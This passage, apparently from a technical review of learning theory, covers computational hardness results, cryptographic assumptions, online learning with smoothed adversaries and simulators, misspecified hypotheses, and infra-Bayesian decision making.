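Similar hardness appears in a *bandit* problem, which has no changing state at all. The agent repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward, and it knows the set of reward functions that might be true. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, construct such a set from logical formulas with n variables. There are three types of action:

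- A single clue action pays between 1/4 and 1/2, and the digits of its reward encode a formula.
- Each of 2^n assignment actions stands for one way of setting the variables to true or false.
- Each of 2^n prize actions may be the one that pays 1.

In some versions of this world there is no prize, and every action except the clue gives zero reward. In the others, one prize action gives a reward of 1, and the first assignment that makes the formula true gives a small reward whose size identifies the prize.

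Suppose one action, the clue, reveals a logical formula, and the best action is the first assignment of the variables that makes the formula true. An agent with unlimited time needs only two trials to find the best action. It tries the clue, works out the assignment, and tries that. But deciding whether any assignment makes a formula true is NP-complete. A polynomial-time agent that can't find such an assignment has to guess, and with 100 variables there are about 10^30 candidates. No polynomial-time agent can succeed on all of these problems unless RP = NP.

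The usual learning tasks are easy on the same set of reward functions. In time on the order of n², or slightly more, an algorithm can find a reward function consistent with past observations, predict a sequence of rewards with a bounded total error, or find the best action for a fully described reward function. Prediction is easy because the guess that untried actions give no reward is nearly always right, and finding the best action is easy because a full description of the reward function includes the prize. The only difficulty is deciding which actions to try. Hiding a formula in the exact digits of a reward is artificial, but Brukhim and colleagues note that a similar construction works with substantial noise if the number of trials may grow roughly as n².

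### Do the worst cases mislead?

These hardness results show that no efficient method works on every problem of a certain type. The problems that arise in practice may be easier. For example, known algorithms learn DNF formulas faster when all examples are equally likely. Only about one example in a billion then satisfies a given conjunction of 30 features, so the learner can ignore long terms and learn DNF formulas of polynomial size in time n^O(log n), for a fixed accuracy. The best known algorithm for arbitrary distributions takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

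The standard PAC guarantee covers all distributions, including those that no efficient process could generate. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) require that a circuit of polynomial size produce the examples. They prove that this makes some classes learnable in polynomial time that would otherwise need exponentially many examples. Their construction uses an *evasive set*, a large set of strings whose members small circuits can rarely produce without storing them. Each rule in the class answers 0 outside the set and may answer anything inside it. An arbitrary distribution could cover the whole set, and the learner would then have to see most of it. But a circuit with a million gates can store only about 10,000 strings of 100 bits, so the learner does well by memorising the labels it has seen and answering 0 otherwise.

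This proof requires no unproved assumptions, but most rules in that class are too complicated for any small circuit to compute. Blanc and colleagues show a similar advantage for rules that small circuits can compute, but they have to assume that one-way functions exist and that some evasive sets have members that are easy to recognise.

The earlier hardness results also hold when the distribution is limited in this way. Pseudorandom functions are unpredictable on uniformly random inputs, which any computer can generate, and a small circuit can store the list of examples that encodes a colouring puzzle. The restriction therefore excludes some implausible environments but leaves many hard ones.

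Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) show in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* that if NP problems were easy on average, an efficient version of Solomonoff's universal prediction would exist. "Easy on average" means that for any efficient way of generating instances of an NP problem, some efficient algorithm solves nearly all of them. The efficient version replaces the shortest program that produces the data with the shortest one that does so within a time limit, and approximating that program's length is enough for prediction.

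Suppose a randomised program of s bits generates a sequence. The theorem says that after a number of rounds on the order of

s / (ε²δ)

the algorithm's forecast is within ε of the correct probabilities on all but a fraction δ of rounds, on average. (The distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event.) For a program of 1,000 bits with ε and δ both 0.1, this is on the order of a million rounds. The algorithm works for every such program, including ones with a hidden state that changes after each output, like the machine that secretly swaps two coins. The guarantee on running time is less encouraging, because it is a polynomial in t^(1/δ), where t is the time the program takes to generate the data. With t = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, that quantity is already 10^30.

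If NP were easy on average, there would be no secure cryptography. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) compares five general learning tasks, from universal prediction down to doing slightly better than chance on a randomly generated circuit. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do any of the five. An efficient learner with a guarantee for every efficiently computable rule is therefore possible only if cryptography fails. It is also possible that some NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Efficient prediction would then be possible for most programs, though perhaps not for all.

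Goldberg and colleagues see no contradiction between the impossibility results and the success of machine learning in practice. The results concern guarantees that cover unrestricted circuits, and nobody has shown that practical methods offer such guarantees. A network may learn to recognise faces because faces have a structure that suits it, and the same network would presumably fail to learn decryption. The hardness results do not identify which natural problems have helpful structure, but they do show that a method's success on many problems is no evidence that it could learn every simple rule from enough data.

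### How secure are the assumptions?

Nearly all of these results are conditional because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. If they were equal, a polynomial-time learner could find a small circuit that fits its data whenever one exists. The table lists the assumption behind each result.

| What is hard | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a three-term DNF formula | NP ≠ RP | Unproved, widely believed |
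| Predicting rules computed by small circuits | One-way functions exist | Unproved, widely believed |
| Learning Boolean formulas or finite automata | Certain number-theoretic codes, such as RSA, are hard to break | Fails against a large quantum computer |
| Learning halfspaces agnostically, with any form of answer | Random parity systems are hard to refute | Unproved |
| Learning intersections of many halfspaces | Finding unusually short vectors in general lattices is hard | Unproved; no better attack in November 2026 |
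| Learning s-term DNF formulas in time around n^(log log s), with a DNF formula as the answer | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | False since October 2026 |
| Learning parities with little memory | None | Proved |

Such assumptions sometimes fail. In 2014 Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz derived several hardness results from a strong assumption about random logical constraints. Other researchers soon refuted the assumption, but later work derived many of the same results from weaker assumptions that have not been refuted so far.

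The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case, was refuted more recently. OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October 2026, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives a short account of it. One result in Servedio's survey used the randomised form of the hypothesis to rule out algorithms that learn s-term DNF formulas in time around n^(log log s) and output a DNF formula. The conclusion may still be true, but it now needs a different proof.

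The refutation makes no difference to the speed of actual learners. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The refutation also doesn't affect results that assume only NP ≠ RP, because a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential but still faster than any polynomial.

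In Servedio's survey, the results based on lattices come from Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov and from related work. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions, and the problem is to find the shortest step between grid points when it is much shorter than any step in another direction. Oded Regev built encryption schemes on the difficulty of this problem. Klivans and Sherstov showed that the decryption can be carried out by an intersection of halfspaces, which answers "yes" only if every halfspace does. If the lattice problem is hard, then for any constant c above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all intersections of n^c halfspaces.

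In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm exploits the algebraic structure that some cryptographic systems use to save time and space. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as n^O(log n) for structured lattices made from a fixed number of components of size n. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security.

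The learning results of Klivans and Sherstov concern lattices without that structure, so the new algorithm does not affect them. It would matter for a hardness result based on structured lattices if the learner had a large quantum computer. Even then, the algorithm's running time of n^O(log n) grows faster than any polynomial, so it would refute a claim that learning takes nearly exponential time but not a claim that it takes more than polynomial time. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and take slightly less than exponential time.

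Much of lattice cryptography rests on the difficulty of *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from linear equations whose answers are slightly wrong. Gupte (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem*, gives a fast quantum algorithm for a closely related problem, but it does not break learning with errors. The known way of converting learning with errors into the related problem yields only a polynomial number of clean quantum samples, fewer than the algorithm needs. A small number of samples is enough to determine the secret, but the algorithm saves time by using many more, as the CNF learner does.

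## Which guarantees survive when data are not independent?

The PAC guarantee depends on independent examples, but most of what an agent sees depends on what came before. Theorists understand the two extremes well. With independent examples, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. If an adversary chooses each example based on the learner's earlier predictions, even some very simple classes become impossible to learn. One is the class of *thresholds*, which has VC dimension 1 and consists of the rules on a line that output 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it.

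### How an adversary defeats a simple rule

Suppose the cut-off lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The adversary first asks about 0.5. If the learner answers 1, the adversary declares that the right answer is 0, which puts the cut-off below 0.5, and next asks about 0.25. If the learner answers 0, the adversary declares that the right answer is 1 and next asks about 0.75. The adversary keeps asking about the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off may still lie. The interval halves each time but is never empty, so some cut-off always fits all the answers the adversary has declared, even though the learner is wrong in every round. A learner that guesses at random is still wrong half the time.

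When examples are independent, the next one after the first m lands in the shrinking interval of possible cut-offs with probability at most 2/(m + 1). A learner that always picks a cut-off consistent with the answers so far can err only on examples in that interval, so it makes fewer than 15 mistakes on average in 1,000 rounds.

The adversary's questions form a tree in which each question leads to one of two others, depending on the right answer. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that this number is also the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee when some rule in the class is always right (recounted in Daga and Ramu, 2026, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*). The dimension is infinite for thresholds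 on a continuous line. If no rule is perfect, the best achievable regret over T rounds is on the order of the square root of the product of T and the Littlestone dimension (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021, *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*).

To keep forcing mistakes, the adversary needs ever finer distinctions between positions. With n possible positions for the cut-off, the Littlestone dimension is log₂ n, rounded down, which is 9 for a thousand positions and 19 for a million. A computer that stores positions as 64-bit numbers can therefore limit its mistakes to 64. The adversary must also control the order of the questions. Devulapalli and Hanneke (2024), in *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning*, show that a learner that chooses which point to predict next makes at most two mistakes on thresholds.

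### Learners that exist but cannot be programmed

If a class has infinite Littlestone dimension, no limit on the number of mistakes can be set in advance, but the learner may still make only finitely many. With thresholds on the whole numbers, it can answer 1 until it meets a number whose right answer is 0. If that number is 1,000, binary search finds the cut-off with at most nine further mistakes. If it is larger, there may be more mistakes. In 2021, Olivier Bousquet and colleagues worked out which classes can be learned with finitely many mistakes, which is known as *universal online learning*.

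Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, ask when a computer program can do the learning. They show that for some classes a suitable learner exists as a mathematical function but no program can carry it out, even though a program can list all the rules in the class. The adversary's answers only have to agree with some rule at each stage, so by changing rules it can produce an endless series of answers that no program generates. No learning program can eventually predict this series without error, because it could then be turned into a program that generates the series.

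A fixed limit on mistakes removes this problem. If a program can list the rules and the Littlestone dimension is finite, some program can learn the class with a limited number of mistakes. Agnostic learning is harder, because a program that learns well whenever some rule fits may run forever on data that no rule fits. Kalociński and Steifer construct a class that a program can learn in the realisable case but that no program can learn agnostically. No such class exists if a program can list the rules.

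### Between independence and an adversary

Few natural processes resemble either extreme. In a *mixing* process the influence of the past fades, so a long run of dependent examples carries as much information as a shorter run of independent ones. In the earlier machine that swaps two hidden coins with probability 0.01, the correlation between tosses shrinks by 2 per cent with each extra step between them. 10,000 of its tosses estimate the long-run share of heads about as accurately as 157 independent ones. Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh, among others, have proved PAC-style bounds for mixing data. These bounds weaken as the influence of the past lasts longer, and they don't cover a process such as a random walk, which never settles into a stable distribution.

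*Online Learning* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011) proposed limiting the adversary's precision instead. In the version researchers now use, a *smoothed* adversary picks a distribution for each example, and its density may be at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution. At σ = 1 the examples are independent, and as σ shrinks towards zero the adversary regains its full power. If σ is 0.01 and the base distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the adversary must spread each example over a total length of at least 0.01. Once the interval that may contain the cut-off is much narrower than that, most examples fall outside it and the learner labels them correctly.

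Every class of finite VC dimension d is learnable under these conditions. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) gives a regret bound of √(T · d · log(T/σ)) when the learner knows the base distribution. Learning is harder when the learner does not know it. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) proves that, in this case, regret for linear predictors of real-valued quantities must be at least of the order of √((1/σ − 1)dT). At σ = 0.01, that is about ten times √(dT).

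Choosing the rule that best fits the past can fail here because one changed label may completely change the choice. In *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026) make the choice more stable by adding fresh random bonuses and penalties to the score of every past prediction before picking the best rule. Their learner does not need to know σ or the base distribution, and its regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors.

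The bounds so far compare the learner with one fixed rule. *Dynamic regret* compares it with a sequence of answers that may change in every round. No learner can keep this small against every sequence, as *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) notes, so the bounds depend on the *path length* P, the total distance that the comparison moves. Suppose the possible answers lie at most a distance D apart, and the loss is convex and changes by at most G per unit of distance. The best achievable dynamic regret is then of the order of

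G√(D(D + P)T)

If D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 100 for a comparison that never moves and about 1,000 for one with a path length of 100. At a path length of 10,000, the bound reaches 10,000, which is the largest regret possible, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Path length does not distinguish a changing world from a fixed one that only appears to change. On Koop's black and white ring, the best forecast jumps between nearly 0 and nearly 1 whenever the agent crosses from one colour to the other. This happens on a steady share of looks, so the path length P grows in proportion to T, and the bound does not guarantee that regret per look will vanish.

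Following a moving answer can also require more movement than the learner is allowed. In *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, Patel (2026) limits the learner's total movement and lets the best answer alternate between the two ends of the range. If the limit is below some constant fraction of the path length, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even if the learner knows every future move of the best answer. In one example with 240 rounds, a learner allowed half the movement it needs incurs at least 24 per cent of the largest possible regret.

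### Replacing independence with a simulator

Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, allow the inputs to depend on one another in any way, but give the learner a simulator that produces artificial sequences of inputs. For example, a learner that predicts frost damage to crops might have a weather model. Each day it sees the weather readings, predicts whether the crop will be damaged, and then learns whether it was. Voitovych and colleagues assume that a fixed rule, settled before the weather was drawn, determines from the readings whether the crop is damaged. The learner's predictions can't affect the weather.

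In an easier case, the learner has a list of all 1,000 inputs in advance but not their labels. Thresholds can label 1,000 points in only 1,001 ways. A learner that always predicts the label given by most of the labellings still possible makes at most nine mistakes, whatever the order of the points. The adversary's halving strategy fails because the learner knows in advance which inputs can appear. A simulator provides only a sample of possible inputs, but for a fixed rule that is nearly as useful as the full list.

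The algorithm, MultiCover, works as follows in its simplest form:

1. Run the simulator N times, and take one input from a random position in each artificial sequence.
2. List every way in which the rules in H can label these N inputs. If H has VC dimension d, the number of ways is at most of the order of N^d.
3. For each labelling, train a standard PAC learner on the N labelled inputs and keep the rule it returns as a candidate.
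4. On the real sequence, predict with a candidate drawn at random in proportion to its weight, then lower the weight of every candidate that was wrong.

One of the labellings in step 2 must be the true one. Its candidate is the one the PAC learner would find from N correctly labelled, independent examples, because separate runs of the simulator are independent even though the inputs within a run are not. This candidate is wrong on about a d/N fraction of inputs. However strongly the positions in a sequence depend on each other, the expected number of errors over the whole sequence is the sum of the expected errors at each position. With N = T, the candidate therefore makes about d errors in total. Finding it among the others adds a regret of about d log T, so the result matches what is possible with independent data.

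The argument fails if the labels depend on future inputs. Suppose the inputs follow a random path through the tree of midpoints, and each label indicates whether the next input will be to the right or left. The learner is then wrong half the time, even if it knows the distribution of the inputs exactly.

### When the simulator is imperfect

Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and simulated distributions of whole sequences, in bits. The regret of the full algorithm, which combines candidate lists of several sizes, is at most of the order of

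d log T + dT/N + d · KL + T · KL / log(1 + N/T)

The last term shrinks very slowly as the number of simulated sequences grows. With T = 1,000 and KL = 0.1, it is about 10 for a million simulated sequences and 3.3 for a trillion. Errors in the simulator also add up over time. A model that is off by 0.01 bits per step has a divergence of 10 bits after 1,000 steps. With a million simulated sequences, the last term is then about 1,000, which is as bad as being wrong at every step. Voitovych and colleagues prove that no algorithm that can only draw complete sequences can do substantially better for every class.

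A *conditional* simulator helps much more. It accepts the real history so far and continues from there, as a weather model does when it starts from today's readings. Given one, Voitovych and colleagues achieve a regret of the order of

√(dT(1 + KL))

For a divergence of 10 bits, 1,000 steps and d = 1, this is about 105. In each round the learner generates possible continuations and labels the future inputs at random. It then works out how well the best rule in H could do if the current label were 1 and if it were 0, and sets the probability of predicting 1 to balance the two cases. The longer a continuation runs, the less it resembles the real data, so the learner divides time into blocks and simulates only to the end of the current one.

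Conditional simulation also makes agnostic learning possible, while drawing complete sequences is not enough. Suppose each of N segments of the line contains a hidden random path of midpoints, and the process picks one of these paths at random and follows it. The labels along each path fit some threshold, but no single threshold fits all the paths. At least a quarter of the time, a learner that draws N sequences will not have seen the path the process follows, so it can only guess the labels. A conditional simulator that receives the first input can reveal the whole path, because that input shows which segment the path is in.

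| | Complete sequences only | Continuations of the real history |
|---|---|---|
| **Some rule in H is right, exact simulator** | Regret about d log T; time exponential in d | Regret about √(dT); polynomial time |
| **Some rule in H is right, imperfect simulator** | Regret about d log T + d · KL, but only with exponentially many samples | Regret about √(dT(1 + KL)); polynomial time |
| **No rule in H need be right** | Regret can grow in proportion to T, even for thresholds | Regret about √(dT(1 + KL)); polynomial time |

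The running times assume that a subroutine finds the best-fitting rule in H in a single step. That search can be infeasible, as the results on halfspaces showed. The exponential time in the first row is necessary even with such a subroutine. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren showed in 2016 that a fast way to fit past data doesn't in general give a fast online learner.

Good conditional simulators exist for some processes that never mix. In a *linear dynamical system*, each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state, plus random noise. If the matrix is unknown, the learner can calculate which matrices are plausible given the states so far, draw one of them and use it to simulate future states. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this works even for systems that wander like a random walk, and even when the data do not allow a good estimate of the matrix. The regret bound is roughly √(dTn³),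 up to a logarithmic factor, so it rises steeply with the number of dimensions n.

### One learner for every fast process

The most general result of Voitovych and colleagues covers every process that some program can sample within a known polynomial time limit. The learner needs no ready-made simulator because it can build a universal one. To do this, it picks a random program, runs it within the time limit and uses the output as an artificial sequence. Short programs are more likely to be picked than long ones.

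Let K be the *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* of the true process, the length in bits of the shortest program that samples it within the limit. The random choice hits on this program with probability of about 1/(K² · 2^K). No sequence can therefore be more than about K² · 2^K times as likely in reality as in the simulation, and the candidate from MultiCover can make at most that many times as many errors as with an exact simulator. The regret is at most of the order of

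d log T + d · K² · 2^K

A single algorithm achieves this for all such processes, without needing the process as input, if some rule in H gives the right labels. Its running time is polynomial in the time limit and in T^d.

The second term doesn't depend on T, so regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. When d = 1, the term is about 100,000 for a process with a 10-bit program. For a 100-bit program it is about 10^34, and the bound guarantees nothing until the learner has seen more rounds than that. An algorithm that takes time exponential in T can reduce the term to about d · K, which is 100 for the 100-bit program. As in the earlier bandit problem, the learner can get enough information from a few rounds, but using it takes too much computation.

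The universal simulator resembles Solomonoff's mixture, which also favours short programs, but Solomonoff's method has to calculate the weight of each program, while this learner only has to draw samples. The learner also doesn't try to predict the inputs, so it can label them well even if they look as random as an encrypted message, provided the labelling rule is simple. Hirahara and Nanashima's methods for predicting the sequence itself work only if one-way functions don't exist.

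A conditional version of the universal simulator would remove the exponential dependence on d and K. It would have to infer which programs could have produced the history so far, and no efficient version exists if one-way functions exist. The factor T^d explains why the result is consistent with cryptography. A class of pseudorandom functions with 128-bit keys can have a VC dimension of up to 128, and no computer could carry out T^128 steps for any useful T.

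### What a small memory can use

None of these methods was designed for a learner with a small fixed memory. MultiCover stores a weight for every candidate, and there can be more than 10^17 candidates with a million simulated inputs and a VC dimension of 3. The conditional method keeps every past example because it has to find the rule that fits them best and give the simulator the full history. The method that adds random bonuses and penalties for smoothed data also keeps every past example.

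A better simulator cannot make up for a lack of memory. In the parity problem, the inputs are strings of random bits, so coin tosses simulate them perfectly, but Raz's lower bound on the number of examples needed still applies.

A small memory also limits the simulator. The improved one-bit rule for the bit-flipping sequence lost 0.48 bits per step because its state left out relevant history. If a simulator that forecasts each input has the same loss, its divergence from the true process grows by 0.48 bits per step. The bound for conditional simulation is then about 69 per cent of T, however long the sequence, even when d = 1. The guarantee is useful only if the loss per step is very small or shrinks over time, and a bounded learner in a large world can't count on either.

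The dynamic regret bound is much easier to use. *Online gradient descent*, which achieves it, stores only its current answer, so its memory doesn't grow with time. After each loss, it moves that answer a short distance in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A larger step size lets it follow faster changes, as in the tracking problems. But the bound assumes convex losses, which rules out most neural networks. It also guarantees little when the best answer keeps moving at a steady rate.

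## How can a learner be judged when its hypotheses leave out the true world?

A learner with a universal simulator can handle any fast process if some rule in its class gives the right labels. If no hypothesis in the class matches the world, the class is *misspecified*. A bounded learner should expect this, because a complete hypothesis would have to describe the learner itself and others at least as complex. Predicting oneself also leads to a contradiction, because an agent that knew its own next move could choose a different one.

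A learner can still learn useful things when its hypotheses leave out the true world. People don't need a model of the atoms in a hot stove to learn that touching it burns. But the usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers.

### Two players who learn about each other

Kosoy and Pathak illustrate the problem with a two-player game in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Both players know the rules, but neither knows the other's strategy. Each assumes the other's strategy is in some class H. But a strategy that does well against everything in H may not be in H, and if both players use a strategy outside H, both have misspecified hypotheses.

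Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and H contains the strategies that choose each move with a fixed probability. A player can beat these by counting the opponent's moves and playing whatever defeats the most common one. But the counting strategy depends on the history of the game, so it isn't in H. Adding it to H doesn't solve the problem, because a good player then has to outguess opponents who count, and the strategy for doing that isn't in H either.

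The *grain of truth problem* is to find a broad, natural class of strategies that contains its own good learners. It matters because, as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993, if each player gives the other's real strategy some probability, however small, play comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nachbar later showed that many natural classes can't meet this condition. The class of all computable strategies fails too, since the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable.

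In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this with an imaginary device, the *reflective oracle*. It answers questions about whether a program will output 1 with probability above some number p, even if the program consults the oracle itself. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. "Yes" would make the program output 0, and "no" would make it output 1, so either fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

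Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to build a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. They proved that players come close to a Nash equilibrium, even in an unknown game, if they repeatedly draw a hypothesis from their current beliefs and act on it for a while. No program can be a reflective oracle, but a program can approach its answers by revising its guesses forever. The result therefore shows that a consistent class exists for idealised players, but it doesn't provide one that a bounded learner can use. Kosoy and Pathak consider the problem still open.

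### How a Bayesian can be confident and wrong

Suppose the earlier coin is really fair, but a Bayesian learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7. The learner multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3 after each head and divides them by 7/3 after each tail, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. After 10,000 tosses, heads or tails will typically be ahead by about 100, which gives odds of more than 10^36 to 1 in favour of one of the wrong hypotheses. The lead keeps returning to zero, however long the tosses go on, so the learner will sooner or later be just as sure of the other hypothesis, even though the coin hasn't changed.

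The same learner does badly on some very simple patterns. Suppose the results come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After the run of 16 heads, the learner favours 0.7 by about 11,000 to 1, but the next 32 results are tails. Over the first ten runs, or 1,023 tosses, it favours the wrong side 341 times, while someone who always expected the last result to repeat would be wrong nine times.

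### Why the guarantee for prediction doesn't carry over to action

The Bayesian learner satisfies an agnostic guarantee. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to each result, the learner's total loss on any sequence is at most ln 2 above that of the better of its two hypotheses. For the fair coin, the learner's loss averages about 0.78 per toss, compared with 0.69 for the correct forecast. The guarantee is possible because the learner can score both hypotheses on every toss, whichever one it favours.

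An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose it has to set 20 switches, and only one of the million or so settings gives a reward. Each trial tests a single setting, so the agent needs about half a million trials on average to find the right one. By contrast, one labelled example tests a million prediction rules at once. Kosoy and Pathak note that in the agnostic version of the bandit problem, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies being compared, and that guarantees can be impossible if that number is infinite. In reinforcement learning, agnostic guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of experience, except in very simple problems.

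Another difficulty is that the world may respond to what the agent does. A shop that cuts its prices and loses money in a price war can't tell from its records how its rival would have behaved if it had kept its prices the same, because the records show the rival responding to the cuts.

An agent may also keep acting on promises about the distant future. The mathematician David Matolcsi, who wrote a critical review of Kosoy's work in 2023, gives an example in which one action always loses some reward and has no other effect. The agent observes a message in Morse code promising a large reward if it keeps choosing this action until step 1,000. The reward never comes, and a new message promises one at step 10,000 instead. Nothing has yet refuted the second promise, so an agent whose prior gives such messages enough weight will obey again, and it may waste much of its life this way.

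This example needs a contrived prior, but it shows that a false hypothesis can do harm for a long time before any observation counts against it. False hypotheses can do less harm in prediction. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's method learns that every second bit in a sequence is 0, even if the bits in between follow no computable pattern and so none of its hypotheses is true of the whole sequence.

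### Hypotheses that leave things open

A person can be sure that every second bit in a sequence is 0 and have no opinion about the others. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel that Kosoy discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021), builds this kind of partial knowledge into the hypotheses. It borrows from the theory of imprecise probability, developed by decision theorists and economists (Kosoy, interviewed in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022). Each hypothesis gives a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. The agent assigns no probabilities to whatever the set leaves open, which is called *Knightian uncertainty*.

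The simplest setting for learning with such hypotheses is the *robust bandit*. The learner has a set of arms (actions) to choose from and a class H of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h gives every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. An adversary picks the true hypothesis h* at the start and keeps it secret. In every round the learner chooses an arm x, the adversary picks any distribution in h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it and collects a known reward for that outcome. The worst-case value of an arm, and the best such value, are

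v(x) = lowest expected reward of x under any distribution in h*(x)

V* = highest v(x) of any arm

and the regret over T rounds is

R(T) = T · V* − (expected total reward)

The comparison is with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it.

For example, a commuter might choose between a train and a bus each day and get a reward of 1 for arriving on time. The true hypothesis allows these probabilities of arriving on time:

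| | Range allowed | Middle of the range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Bus | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The best worst-case value V* is 0.6, so the benchmark over 1,000 days is 600 on-time arrivals. A commuter who takes the train can be sure of at least that many on average. A commuter who treated every probability in a range as equally likely would take the bus and expect 700. If the bus arrived on time only 40 per cent of the time, that commuter's regret would be 200.

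The comparison can also be very lenient. Suppose the bus is in fact on time on 90 per cent of days and the train on 60 per cent. Someone who always takes the train has no regret, even though the bus would have given 300 more punctual arrivals. But if the class also contains the true hypothesis that the bus is on time at least 85 per cent of the time, low regret against that hypothesis requires about 850 punctual arrivals. A learner with low regret for every hypothesis in H therefore has to do nearly as well as the most useful true one guarantees.

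*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies the idea to games like the one between Alice and Bob, except that Alice doesn't know the payoffs. Each of her hypotheses specifies the payoffs but not Bob's behaviour. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose left or right, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if both choose left, 0.5 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. She can guarantee an average of 1/3 per round by choosing left a third of the time. Low regret means she gets close to this amount while still learning the payoffs, however Bob plays. She never needs a hypothesis about Bob's strategy, so it doesn't matter that a correct one would be too complex for her.

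Smoothed adversaries in online learning are a special case, because the distributions whose density stays below a fixed limit form a credal set. But in that setting the learner knows the set in advance and is compared with the best rule in hindsight, which is a harder standard.

### Updating without abandoning a plan

Replacing a distribution with a set of distributions makes it harder to learn from evidence. An agent that applies Bayes' rule to each one can later reject its own plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins a prize. If it isn't, the agent is told so and must bet on whether it is red or black, for the same prize.

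Before the draw, planning to bet on black gives a 2/3 chance of the prize whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, since the agent wins if any of those 60 balls is drawn. Planning to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance, because there may be no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. By Bayes' rule, the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The worst case for red is now better than the worst case for black, so the agent switches to red.

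Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe how infra-Bayesianism prevents this. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a reward f the value

λ · (expected value of f under μ) + b

After an observation, the agent does not rescale the probabilities of the remaining possibilities to sum to 1. It adds the expected reward from the possibilities it has ruled out to the offset b. If the urn contains y yellow balls, the offset is y/90. Betting on black is then worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90, which is 2/3 for every y, while betting on red is worth (30 + y)/90, which is 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent still bets on black. If the set contains only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

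Aryal and colleagues programmed an agent that works this way, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent only has to store the corner points of the set. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. Since the agent was designed to guard against the worst case, this result mainly shows that the mathematics can run on a computer for small problems. The agent also chose the best strategy in *Newcomb's problem*. In this problem, an open box contains a thousand dollars, and an accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take the closed box alone. Problems like this arise when other agents can predict the learner.

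### An efficient learner

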